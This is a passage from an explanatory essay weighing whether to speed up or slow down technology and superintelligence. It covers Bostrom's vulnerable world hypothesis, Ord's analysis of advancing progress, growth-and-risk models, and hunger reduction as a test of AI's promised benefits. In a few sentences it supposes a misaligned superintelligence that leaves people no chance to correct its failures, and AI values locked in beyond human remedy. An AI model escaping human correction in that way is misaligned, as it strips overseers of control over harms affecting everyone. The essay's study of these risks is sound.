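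The case for postponing a dangerous technology is weaker if humanity faces a high risk from other causes in the meantime, but natural hazards add very little to that risk. Waiting a century would expose humanity to a natural extinction risk of less than 1%, and probably about 0.1% or less. Protection from asteroids is therefore a poor reason to hurry, though someone who thinks nuclear war or engineered disease will probably end humanity soon has a better reason.

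### Mistakes that people could repair

Leaded petrol, asbestos, DDT and ozone-destroying CFCs were all meant to help people, but they harmed millions. Technology's record is good partly because people noticed such harms and reduced them, as they did with CFCs through the Montreal Protocol. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) treats the best reply to people who worry about new technology as being that societies allow most innovation and deal with problems as they appear. He writes that for each hard case, such as asbestos or climate change, existing institutions have largely overcome the early problems of thousands of other innovations.

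But this method requires people to survive the first failure. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would stay inert. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but the scientists could correct their theory afterwards. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, proved them right. Bostrom and Nielsen both remark that it was lucky the scientists were wrong about the lithium and not about the atmosphere. If they had been wrong about the atmosphere, nobody would have been left to correct the mistake.

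The method also requires time. Nielsen argues that defences against new threats often depend on a coordinated response by the whole of society, which can move only as fast as its institutions. His example is fire, which people handle well mainly by protecting their surroundings rather than by relying on safer matches. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials, building codes and detection. Legislatures and building inspectors would not work ten times faster just because machines discovered new dangers ten times faster.

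The past record of progress is most informative about technologies that arrive gradually and do limited damage when they fail. A faulty self-driving car can kill people, but engineers can study the crash and recall the model. A misaligned superintelligence might leave people no chance to study the failure and correct it. If weaker systems fail first in similar ways, people could learn from those failures, and the past record would be a better guide to superintelligence.

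### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls so far, none of them black, and Bostrom thinks this was luck and owed little to careful policy.

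His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. That is, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, as in the present world, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity is in no danger of extinction.

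Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could do this.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes too easy. Nuclear bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery are enough to make one. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

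In a Type-2a vulnerability, only powerful actors can cause the destruction, but they have strong incentives to do it. The Cold War became more stable once each side could hide missiles in submarines and retaliate after an attack. If submarines had been easy to track, whichever side struck first might have escaped retaliation, and fear of being attacked first could have led either side to start a war.

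A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many people each do a little damage for private gain. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, in which ordinary driving and heating would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. He suspects that half the world's population would take part in something equally ruinous to save less than 1% of their income.

A Type-0 vulnerability is an accident. The inventors go ahead because they wrongly believe the benefits outweigh the risks, and they would do so even if everyone were cooperating.

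The Singularity could fit more than one of these descriptions. If a company builds a misaligned superintelligence after sincerely judging it safe, the disaster is Type-0. If the company knows the danger but builds it anyway for fear that a rival will build one first, the disaster is Type-2a. The machine could be identical in both cases, but the remedies differ. An enforceable agreement between rivals could prevent the Type-2a disaster. Only better knowledge or more caution could prevent the Type-0 disaster, since it would happen even if the rivals agreed perfectly.

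Bostrom rejects a halt to all invention because it is unrealistic and because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. For a general defence, he looks to much stronger policing and global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A state might have only days or hours between a dangerous discovery and its first use, so the system would have to exist beforehand.

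He admits that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. His proposal also has a gap for AI, because surveillance can stop only what the authorities forbid, and a Type-0 disaster could come from something they have approved.

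### The case for open inquiry

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that some inventions could destroy civilization but still defends free inquiry. Its main point is that one invention can protect against the dangers of another. For example, cheap and effective vaccines would limit the harm from an engineered disease without requiring surveillance of every laboratory. If every dangerous invention has a possible countermeasure, developing many technologies at once makes it more likely that the countermeasure arrives in time.

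For example, suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote, and civilisation ends if the black ball comes out before the antidote. If the balls are drawn one at a time, the risk is 50%. If they are drawn five at a time, the black ball and the antidote have a 44% chance of coming out together, which is harmless, and the risk falls to 28%. Faster drawing also helps a civilisation that can survive the black ball for a while without the antidote, because it shortens the wait.

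The argument's weak point is that antidotes take time to deploy. Suppose a vaccine takes five years to put into use, however fast research goes. At the old pace of research, scientists discover it 20 years before the disease it prevents, so it is ready with 15 years to spare. If research goes ten times as fast, the lead shrinks to two years and the world is unprotected for three. If the disease comes 20 years before the vaccine instead, the same acceleration cuts the unprotected period from 25 years to seven. Faster research can therefore shorten a period of danger or create one, depending on which discovery comes first. The argument also assumes that every black ball has an antidote, which nobody knows to be true.

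The essay's argument about surveillance is stronger. States have committed many of the worst mass killings in history, often against their own people. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population. A world government strong enough to stop every dangerous experiment would be strong enough to commit mass killings everywhere. It would also have reasons to keep powerful weapons and to build very capable AI for its own use. And governments don't always use their power to reduce risks, as when many states subsidise fossil fuels.

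In the comments, one reader objected that none of this really contradicts Bostrom, and the essay's author replied by quoting his statement that a general defence against such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The reader's point is stronger, because Bostrom says only what a general defence would require if such an invention appeared, and declines to judge whether it would be worth it. But the essay's argument doesn't depend on Bostrom advocating surveillance, because a surveillance state is not a general defence if it would itself be likely to cause a catastrophe.

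### How vulnerable the world is

Nielsen is torn between the two sides. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he writes that for most of his life he believed in what he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, roughly that civilisation-ending capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if policing and government stay as they are. On that view, societies should pursue science aggressively and restrict only its obviously harmful uses, as they did with leaded petrol. He now doubts that this principle can hold for ever, but wants any replacement to keep most of the benefits of a liberal society. One idea he sketches is "provably beneficial surveillance".

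In his best argument against relying on the past record, he imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and whose sands are grains of magnesium with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. But once they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them can start a blaze that feeds on the carbon dioxide and spreads across the sands. Their safety record is perfect until then only because they don't understand chemistry.

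For the same reason, natural history gives little reassurance about what a superintelligence might find. A common argument is that any simple, catastrophic reaction would already have happened in nature if it were possible. But chemical combinations arise in nature at random, and even billions of years cover only a tiny fraction of them. Someone who understands the chemistry can search directly for the dangerous ones, and a superintelligence would understand far more.

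The planet proves only that such a world is possible. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to cause catastrophic harm, but he concedes that this belief comes from intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists share it more often than economists because their training gives them a sense of how much remains to be discovered in matter. That may explain the disagreement, but it doesn't show who is right, since economists may have a better sense of how scarcity and incentives would get in the way.

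By 2026 Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, and his answer depends on the period. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. Today, he argues, bioengineering plausibly lets smaller groups cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost. Over the same period life expectancy more than doubled and child mortality fell steeply. These welfare figures would have looked just as good in 1962, just before the Cuban Missile Crisis, as in earlier years.

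## Whether faster progress is better if humanity must end

Even if technology keeps improving lives, people shouldn't necessarily want progress to come sooner. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that progress has made lives longer, freer and more prosperous. He argues that the value of bringing further progress forward depends on what will eventually end humanity, which writers on the value of progress rarely mention.

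### Skipping a year

Ord imagines a graph of quality of life over time, with a curve that mostly rises. A burst of faster progress puts everything, including science, the economy, institutions and moral norms, permanently a year ahead of schedule. This shifts the whole curve one year to the left. Because the curve mostly rises, most years are better than they would have been.

But the curve has to stop somewhere. The end date might not depend on progress, for example if humanity lasts until the sun burns out. In that case, moving the curve one year earlier means that humanity skips a year at today's quality and gets an extra year at the final quality, which could be much higher.

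If technological progress is what ends humanity, faster progress brings the end sooner. For example, some technology might always lead to extinction soon after its discovery, so discovering it a year sooner would bring extinction a year sooner. Humanity would then lose a year at today's quality of life and gain nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

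The following numbers are invented and are not Ord's. Suppose humanity has ten years left, and quality of life starts at 1.0 and rises by 0.1 a year.

| Course | Quality in each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.0, 1.1, … 1.9 | 14.5 |
| One year ahead, fixed end | 1.1, 1.2, … 2.0 | 15.5 |
| One year ahead, moving end | 1.1, 1.2, … 1.9, then nothing | 13.5 |

Let p be the probability that the end date moves. Humanity gives up a year worth 1.0 whether or not it moves, and gains a year worth 2.0 with probability 1 − p. The shift is beneficial on average only if (1 − p) × 2.0 is more than 1.0, so p must be below 50%. More generally, (1 − p) times the quality of the extra year must exceed the quality of a year today.

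Ord notes that, by the same reasoning, if the final years are ten times as good as the present, a 10% chance of a fixed end date is enough to make advancing progress worthwhile on average. He thinks this is a promising way to defend progress. This defense should appeal even more to someone who expects the Singularity to make life a hundred times better, since a 1% chance would then be enough.

However, this defence assumes that humanity can lose only one year by hurrying. If hurrying made extinction more likely, and not just earlier, humanity could lose all its remaining years. In the example with a fixed end, a 6.5% chance of immediate extinction would cancel the whole benefit of being a year ahead.

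An intelligence explosion would also change the pace of progress, not just put humanity one year ahead. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord calls a lasting change of pace a speed-up and treats it separately. Suppose the ten-year course runs at double speed, so that each level of quality lasts six months. If the end date moves, the course ends after five years and the total falls from 14.5 to 7.25. If the end date is fixed, quality keeps rising to 2.9 and the total is 19.5. The speed-up raises the expected total only if p, the probability that the end date moves, is below about 41%. In this example, doubling the pace therefore requires more confidence in a fixed end than a one-year shift does.

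Ord argues that the historical evidence, however good, doesn't show whether progress will shorten humanity's future. He doesn't say which kind of end is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad. He thinks economists missed the problem because they usually model progress as continuing forever. In those models there is always more of the curve to bring forward, so nobody goes without the missing year. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which early investors are paid with later investors' money.

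The argument also depends on population ethics. It works on any view on which a future is worse if it has less well-being both in total and on average. On the person-affecting view, it matters much less whether humanity ends in 2500 or 2501, because the people who would have been born in the last year never exist and so lose nothing. Someone who holds this view should worry about a change in the end date mainly if humanity could end within the lifetimes of people now alive, which is what many critics of superintelligence fear.

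### Discounting, natural disasters and stasis

Most economic models discount future well-being, and even a tiny discount rate can reverse Ord's result. Suppose the example lasts 100 years instead of ten, with quality still rising by 0.1 a year. If being a year ahead also brings the end a year earlier, it adds 0.1 in each of the first 99 years and loses 10.9 in the last, for a net loss of 1.0. At a discount rate of 0.2% a year, the last year counts 82% as much as the first, and the loss becomes a small gain.

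Ord replies that progress would then be good only because society is impatient and neglects later losses, which he calls "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". He agrees that money should count for less in the future, since richer people get less out of each extra dollar, but this doesn't apply to his curve, which measures well-being itself. He also cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when others receive a benefit, even if they want their own benefits soon. The chance that humanity will no longer exist is a better reason to discount, but it can't settle the matter here, because the question is whether faster progress changes that chance.

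Another objection is that progress could postpone the end by protecting humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ord answers that natural extinction risk is already very low, while progress seems to be adding larger risks. He would be delighted if someone showed that progress lengthens humanity's future, but that would be a new argument, about how long people exist rather than how well they live.

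Many people defend progress by pointing out how bad it would be to stop. Aschenbrenner, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, writes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Ord accepts that progress may well be better than stasis, even if it eventually kills everyone. But someone can think it would be terrible to stop and still see no benefit in going faster. For example, some people say the economy needs steady growth to stay stable, which may be a good reason to raise growth from 2% but could equally be a reason not to raise it from 5%.

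*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, arguing from the other side, similarly concedes that both advancing and freezing technology carry risks, since freezing technology would not freeze society in its present state. People who agree about this can still disagree about whether to accelerate, change the order in which technologies arrive, or stop.

If advancing all progress together would be bad but advancing some of it would be good, then advancing only the rest must be even worse than advancing everything. Ord suggests that we might then be right to speed up moral and institutional progress while delaying technology, science and economic growth. He points out that this position, differential progress, is much narrower than the claim that progress is good.

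### How growth could shorten a dangerous period

Faster progress could also improve humanity's chance of survival by shortening a dangerous period. Suppose humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction every year until it has developed good defences, which will take 50 years. Its chance of surviving is 0.99 to the power of 50, or 60.5%. If progress goes twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance of survival rises to 77.8%. But if the danger instead comes from 50 new inventions, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone when somebody first tries it, the chance of survival is 60.5% at any speed, since people will eventually try all 50.

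Bostrom calls these "state risk", which lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, and "transition risk", which comes from taking a new step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with state risk. They assume that the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, and add up the rate over all future years. If this cumulative risk is X, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is e^(−X).

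Faster growth means spending less time at each level of technology, so it reduces the total risk of catastrophe, added up over all future years, if that total is finite. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain anyway. In this simple model, faster growth therefore never makes long-term survival less likely, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. Permanent stagnation is eventually fatal because the yearly risk never falls. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000.

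But this model doesn't explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the risk, perhaps by banning a dangerous process or paying for disease monitoring. Technology makes the world more dangerous if the government does nothing, but the risk would fall if people kept their consumption constant and spent all the gains from growth on safety.

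Richer people are willing to spend more on safety because another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while staying alive matters at least as much as before. In the model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being has an upper limit.

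The best policy keeps the benefit of consuming 1% more equal to the harm of raising the hazard rate by 1%. That harm is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of civilisation's future. When γ is above 1, this benefit shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off, so the hazard rate has to shrink too. The hazard rate rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as a country develops.

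The result doesn't require an unusually far-sighted government. The paper's simulation uses a discount rate of 2% a year, growth of 2% and a γ of 1.5, all ordinary values in economics. It sets today's hazard rate at 0.1% a year, and the rate starts to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of long-term survival is about 65%.

A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival from 65% to only about 65.7%, because it skips ten years with a risk of roughly 0.1% each. Permanently doubling the growth rate would help far more. It would at least halve the cumulative hazard, raising the chance of survival to at least the square root of 0.65, or about 81%. The effect is large because the hazard rate in this simulation falls very slowly, eventually by only 0.4% a year, which leaves a dangerous period of centuries for faster growth to shorten.

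Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose today's hazard rate to match a figure economists often cite and picked the date of the peak for clarity, so these percentages are not forecasts. The survival result also depends on γ. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain in the long run. If it is below 1, faster growth can also bring catastrophe sooner, which is close to Ord's moving end date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a value above 1 because most of the evidence they cite supports it.

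### Where the result fails

The simple model assumes that everything relevant to risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, which falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is time, however fast technology grows. If technology grows in proportion to t^0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows in proportion to t^1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. An intelligence explosion could easily be like this, since society's defences would not speed up along with AI research.

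The government in the model also makes the best possible trade-off between consumption and safety, but real governments have rivals. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, a commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. If so, growing richer doesn't necessarily make countries safer, and they might spend the money on more weapons. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds a problem specific to AI. The values of powerful systems might be locked in before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk, and people might then be unable to introduce the safety measures they could afford.

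Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely accept these limits. They say that poor policy can reduce or reverse the benefit of faster growth, and that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the world safer.

Transition risk is a more serious problem for applying the paper to the Singularity. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact". If running two experiments at once is exactly as dangerous as running them one after the other, speed makes no difference, as the economist Charles Jones assumes in his models of AI risk. If running them at once is more dangerous, faster growth increases the risk unless policy makes up for it. If all risk is transition risk, stopping completely is safest.

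A good policy response can make faster growth safer even here, because some safety measures cover many experiments at once. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases works equally well however many laboratories are running. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and according to the paper, its model exaggerates the savings from running experiments at the same time.

*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, uses the paper to argue that slowing AI down may be the biggest risk of all, because if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less exposure to danger. This is true if the danger comes from the time between steps. But if it comes from the steps themselves, five years is no safer than 20, and could be more dangerous if people need time to learn from one step before taking the next.

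In the abstract of a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". To use invented numbers, suppose that a given course of development at today's pace carries a 10% risk from existing dangers and a 2.5% risk from new experiments, and that doubling the pace halves the first risk and doubles the second. At twice the pace, each risk is 5%, so the total falls from 12.5% to about 10%. At ten times the pace, the risks are 1% and 25%, for a total of about 26%. Moderate acceleration could therefore be safer than today's pace even if an intelligence explosion would be far more dangerous.

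The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the revision's statement that the safest growth rate can be finite but is above zero whenever there is any state risk. The newsletter concludes, "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But the quoted statement rules out only a complete stop. If AI is already developing faster than the safest rate, slowing down would reduce the risk.

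Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to a single AI company. A model poses a risk for as long as it runs, and moving to a stronger one adds a separate risk. Going slower adds months of risk from running models and leaves the risk from moving to stronger ones unchanged, so delay alone makes things worse. Delay helps if the company uses the time for safety research, which makes every later model less dangerous.

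In Gan's scenario, the company first does only safety research and then repeats its original development plan, finishing at most a year late. Computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can follow the plan with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety research. The risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% comes from one forecasting group's worked example, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. If the reduction is small, keeping the risk low could take years of delay.

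### The cost of delay

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the largest estimate of what is lost through delay, though he thinks safety matters more than speed. He supposes that humanity settles the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and that ten billion people could live happy lives around each of ten trillion stars. Every second of delay would then lose about 100 trillion possible human lives, or about 10^29 if the people were computer simulations.

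This case for speed is weaker than it seems, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically speed up or delay settlement by only years or decades. A delay of ten million years would use up 1% of a billion-year future. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Ord's formula helps explain why. With a fixed end date, arriving a year sooner is worth the difference between final and present quality, whether the future lasts a thousand years or a billion. The value of surviving, however, grows with every extra year. Suppose that in the ten-year example quality reached 2.0 and then stayed there for another 1,000 years. Being a year ahead would still be worth 1.0, but the whole future would be worth about 2,000, so an extra extinction risk of 1 in 2,000 would cancel the benefit of hurrying.

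Bostrom's conclusion relies on the impersonal view, since nearly all the lives in his estimate belong to people who don't exist yet. He acknowledges that speed matters much more if only existing people count, because many of them will die before life-extending technology arrives.

Even on the impersonal view, delay is worthwhile only if it makes people safer. Bostrom's figure of ten million years is a measure of how much safety is worth, and humanity could not just wait that long. If humanity faces a 0.1% risk each year from other causes, and safe superintelligence would remove that risk, a ten-year delay lowers its chance of survival by about one percentage point. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to reduce the risk from the Singularity by roughly one point, and a century's delay would have to reduce it by nearly ten.

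## Ending hunger as a test of the promised benefits

Delay also harms people who are already alive, and hunger is the clearest example. Nearly everyone agrees that hunger is bad, and an essay Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager promised that the Singularity would end it. People have reduced hunger a great deal with ordinary inventions, so we can ask what a superintelligence would add.

### How many people go hungry

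Five United Nations agencies published the newest hunger figures in July 2026, in *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World*. They estimate that about 645 million people faced hunger in 2025, according to UN News (2026). That is 7.8% of the world's population, down from 8.1% in 2024 and 8.6% in 2022. Eco-Business' *UN report* explains that a person counts as hungry if they regularly eat too little for a healthy life. Because the agencies can't survey everyone, they give a range of 608 to 696 million for 2025.

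The longer trend is less encouraging. Down To Earth's *Global hunger falls in 2025 but world remains off track* (2026) reports that 61 million more people were hungry in 2025 than in 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic. The hungry share of humanity was 8% in 2015, so it hardly changed over a decade in which computers became able to write essays and programs. World population grew by about 800 million in that time, so farmers and traders fed roughly 750 million more people without bringing hunger much closer to an end.

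Africa now has more hungry people than Asia (309 million compared with 292 million), and a far higher share of its people are hungry (20% compared with 6%). The International Panel of Experts on Sustainable Food Systems blames conflict, climate shocks, debt and dependence on imported food.

In 2015 governments set a goal of ending hunger by 2030. UN agencies now expect 510 to 520 million people to be hungry that year, according to WHO's *UN report* (2026). They had expected 503 million before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East raised energy and fertiliser prices. Extreme weather and cuts to foreign aid could raise the number further.

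### What fertiliser and new seeds achieved

In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world would soon run short of wheat. Crops need nitrogen in a form they can absorb, and farmers depended on manure and on mined nitrates that would eventually run out. Critics replied that people could eat other foods or use their land better. Roots of Progress' *Solutionism, part 1* recounts that Crookes thought such adjustments too small and looked to synthetic fertiliser instead. In 1909 Fritz Haber made ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had a factory making it. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the resulting fertiliser fed about 48% of the world's people.

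Traditional wheat and rice could not make full use of fertiliser, because heavy doses made the tall plants topple over. In the 1950s and 1960s, Norman Borlaug's team in Mexico and rice breeders in the Philippines developed shorter, stiffer varieties that put more of their energy into grain. The spread of these and other high-yielding varieties from 1965 became known as the Green Revolution.

*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates the effect of better seeds. That effect is hard to separate from other changes in a growing economy, so the paper uses the dates on which international research centres released new varieties of each crop. Wheat, rice and maize came first, in the mid-1960s, and most other crops followed from the late 1970s. The centres gave the seeds to any country that wanted them, so the dates did not depend on how well a particular country was doing.

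They first compared crops within the same country and year. Before the new varieties arrived, the crops that would get them followed the same trend as other crops. Ten years after the first release, their yields had risen 9% relative to the others, and after 40 years the gap was 75%.

To estimate the effect on whole countries, Gollin and colleagues weighted each crop's gain by its share of a country's harvest before 1965. The predicted boost was therefore large and early for countries that grew mostly wheat and rice, and small and late for those that grew mostly cassava. They then examined whether countries with a larger predicted boost became richer.

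"Two Blades of Grass" estimates that the Green Revolution's new varieties raised yields of food crops in the developing world by 44% between 1965 and 2010. It also estimates that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in those countries would have been 17% lower in 2010, and the total loss by then would have been $83 trillion, about a year of the world's output.

The yield estimates are firmer than the income estimates, because many countries that grow wheat and rice are in Asia, where economies also grew quickly for other reasons that no statistical method can entirely rule out. But even a quarter of the estimated loss would be enormous compared with the cost of the research. Anyone who wants to slow technology down has to weigh the losses from delays like this one.

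The delay would also have added 223 million people to the developing world by 2010, because families had fewer children as they became better off. This makes it hard to assess the popular claim, which Fourie repeats in *Why Should We Thank Neil Armstrong for Our Daily Bread?*, that Borlaug saved perhaps a billion lives. An earlier version of the study by Gollin and colleagues did find that the new varieties reduced deaths as well as births. But reaching a figure of a billion requires guessing how many people would have starved and how many would have found another way to cope.

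Africa gained least from the Green Revolution. Breeders in rich countries had spent decades on wheat, rice and maize, so they had good plants to start from. They knew far less about cassava, sorghum and millet, on which many Africans depend, and the later varieties of these crops brought only modest gains. An AI that sped up plant breeding could plausibly help, because these crops had lacked research.

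### People who starve while there is food

Growing more food does not ensure that hungry people get it. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people starve when they can no longer obtain food, and that this often happens while food is available. People use their land, savings or labour to grow food or get it in exchange. Sen called what they can obtain this way their entitlement. If the price of rice triples and a labourer's wage stays the same, the labourer may starve even though there is plenty of rice nearby.

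Sen's best-known example is the Bengal famine of 1943, in which he estimated that about three million people died. By his figures, Bengal's food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had raised rice prices much faster than rural wages. Critics such as the economist Peter Bowbrick replied that the harvest statistics were unreliable and that the shortage was real and large. They may be right about Bengal, but Sen never claimed that harvests don't matter, and he had other cases, including Bangladesh in 1974, where famine came in a year with more food per person than the years around it.

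Sudan, where a civil war began in 2023, is a recent test of the theory. NE Herald's *Pakistan among world's top 10 hunger hotspots as acute food crisis deepens* reports that the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, the system aid agencies use to grade food crises, identified famine in parts of Sudan and in Gaza Governorate in 2025. Yet the UN's food agency had estimated Sudan's 2024 grain harvest at slightly above the average of the previous five years. This fits Sen's claim that a country can have a famine without a failed harvest. The claim also fits the explanation in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) that conflict in Sudan, the Sahel and the Democratic Republic of Congo is cutting millions of people off from their farmland or their income.

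Sen's theory fits less well in El Fasher, a city in Darfur that a paramilitary force besieged for about 18 months. Fighters kept food out, so there was very little in the city at any price. The theory covers what people can obtain lawfully, and Sen acknowledged that it leaves out looting and similar violations. Alex de Waal, who studies famine, argues in *Mass Starvation* (2017) that modern famines are mostly the result of political and military decisions. On either explanation, a better variety of sorghum would not have fed the people there.

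But most of the world's 645 million hungry people eat too little year after year because they are poor, not because of a famine. Technology can help them get more food. The Green Revolution gave small farmers more to eat and sell, and made grain cheaper for everyone who bought it.

Better farming can reduce only part of the price of food. According to WHO, 70 to 75% of what consumers pay for food goes to processing, transport, retail and other steps after it leaves the farm. If an invention halved the cost of growing food and nothing else changed, shop prices would fall by at most 15%.

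### What it would cost to end hunger now

Money can relieve poverty without any new inventions. Ceres2030, a project of economists and crop researchers, estimated in 2020 that ending hunger by 2030 would take about $33 billion a year in extra public spending. Donors would pay $14 billion and the governments of poorer countries $19 billion, for things like irrigation, storage, farm research and support for the poorest families. The money would also double the incomes of 545 million small farmers and their families. Researchers at the University of Bonn and the UN's food agency estimated $39 to $50 billion a year. In 2025, with five years left instead of ten, the World Food Programme estimated $93 billion.

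The highest of these figures is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, or about $144 a year for each hungry person. The estimates may still be too low. Ceres2030 counted hunger as ended once 3% of people or fewer were undernourished, which would leave almost 250 million people hungry at today's population. Spending on irrigation also cannot get food to people under siege. The evidence suggests that existing means could end most hunger cheaply and that ending the rest depends on peace.

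Governments have had these estimates for years and have recently been cutting aid, which is a problem for the view that the world needs a superintelligence to feed everyone. Rich countries would hardly notice the cost now, so becoming much richer through the Singularity might not make them more willing to pay it. A superintelligence could perhaps make the decision for them, but only if humans had lost control of much else. The best answer is that it could make poor people rich enough to no longer depend on anyone's generosity.

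### What more powerful AI might add

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. He also hopes it will help bring about a second Green Revolution, with better crops and more efficient supply chains. Torero makes the same comparison in *The Second Green Revolution Will Be Digitized* (2023) and expects digital tools to help farmers grow more with fewer resources.

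Amodei's dream scenario for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technologies. He puts income per person in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000, compared with $75,000 in the United States. If it grew by 20% a year, the African figure would reach about $12,400 in ten years, which is close to China's level today. At 7% a year, which very few countries have ever sustained, the same rise would take 27 years.

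Amodei is much less sure of this growth than of the medical advances. He is "hopeful, though not confident", because economies involve many human constraints and because corruption and poverty reinforce each other. He would regard it as a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else. He also sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace. This may be his most important doubt about ending hunger, since war causes the worst of it and a besieging army could use AI as readily as a relief agency could.

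Weather forecasting in India gives some idea of what present AI can do for poor farmers. About half of India's farmland depends on rain alone. Farmers who sow too early can lose their seed if the first rains stop, so it helps them to know weeks ahead when the monsoon will arrive. Burlig, Jina and colleagues tested this in *The value of forecasts* by randomly assigning 250 villages to receive a forecast, an offer of insurance or neither. The forecast changed what farmers expected and how much land they cultivated. *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, an earlier account of the trial, reports that farmers whose forecast was worse than they had expected planted much less land and spent less on some supplies.

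The trial predates the AI forecasts, so it shows only that farmers act on a forecast they trust. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) then tested how well six AI weather models predict the monsoon's local arrival. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts based on two AI models to 38 million farmers. According to Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*, the system correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's advance. The economist Michael Kremer thinks each dollar the government spent was likely worth more than $100 to farmers, but he helps lead the project, and his estimate doesn't measure whether hunger fell.

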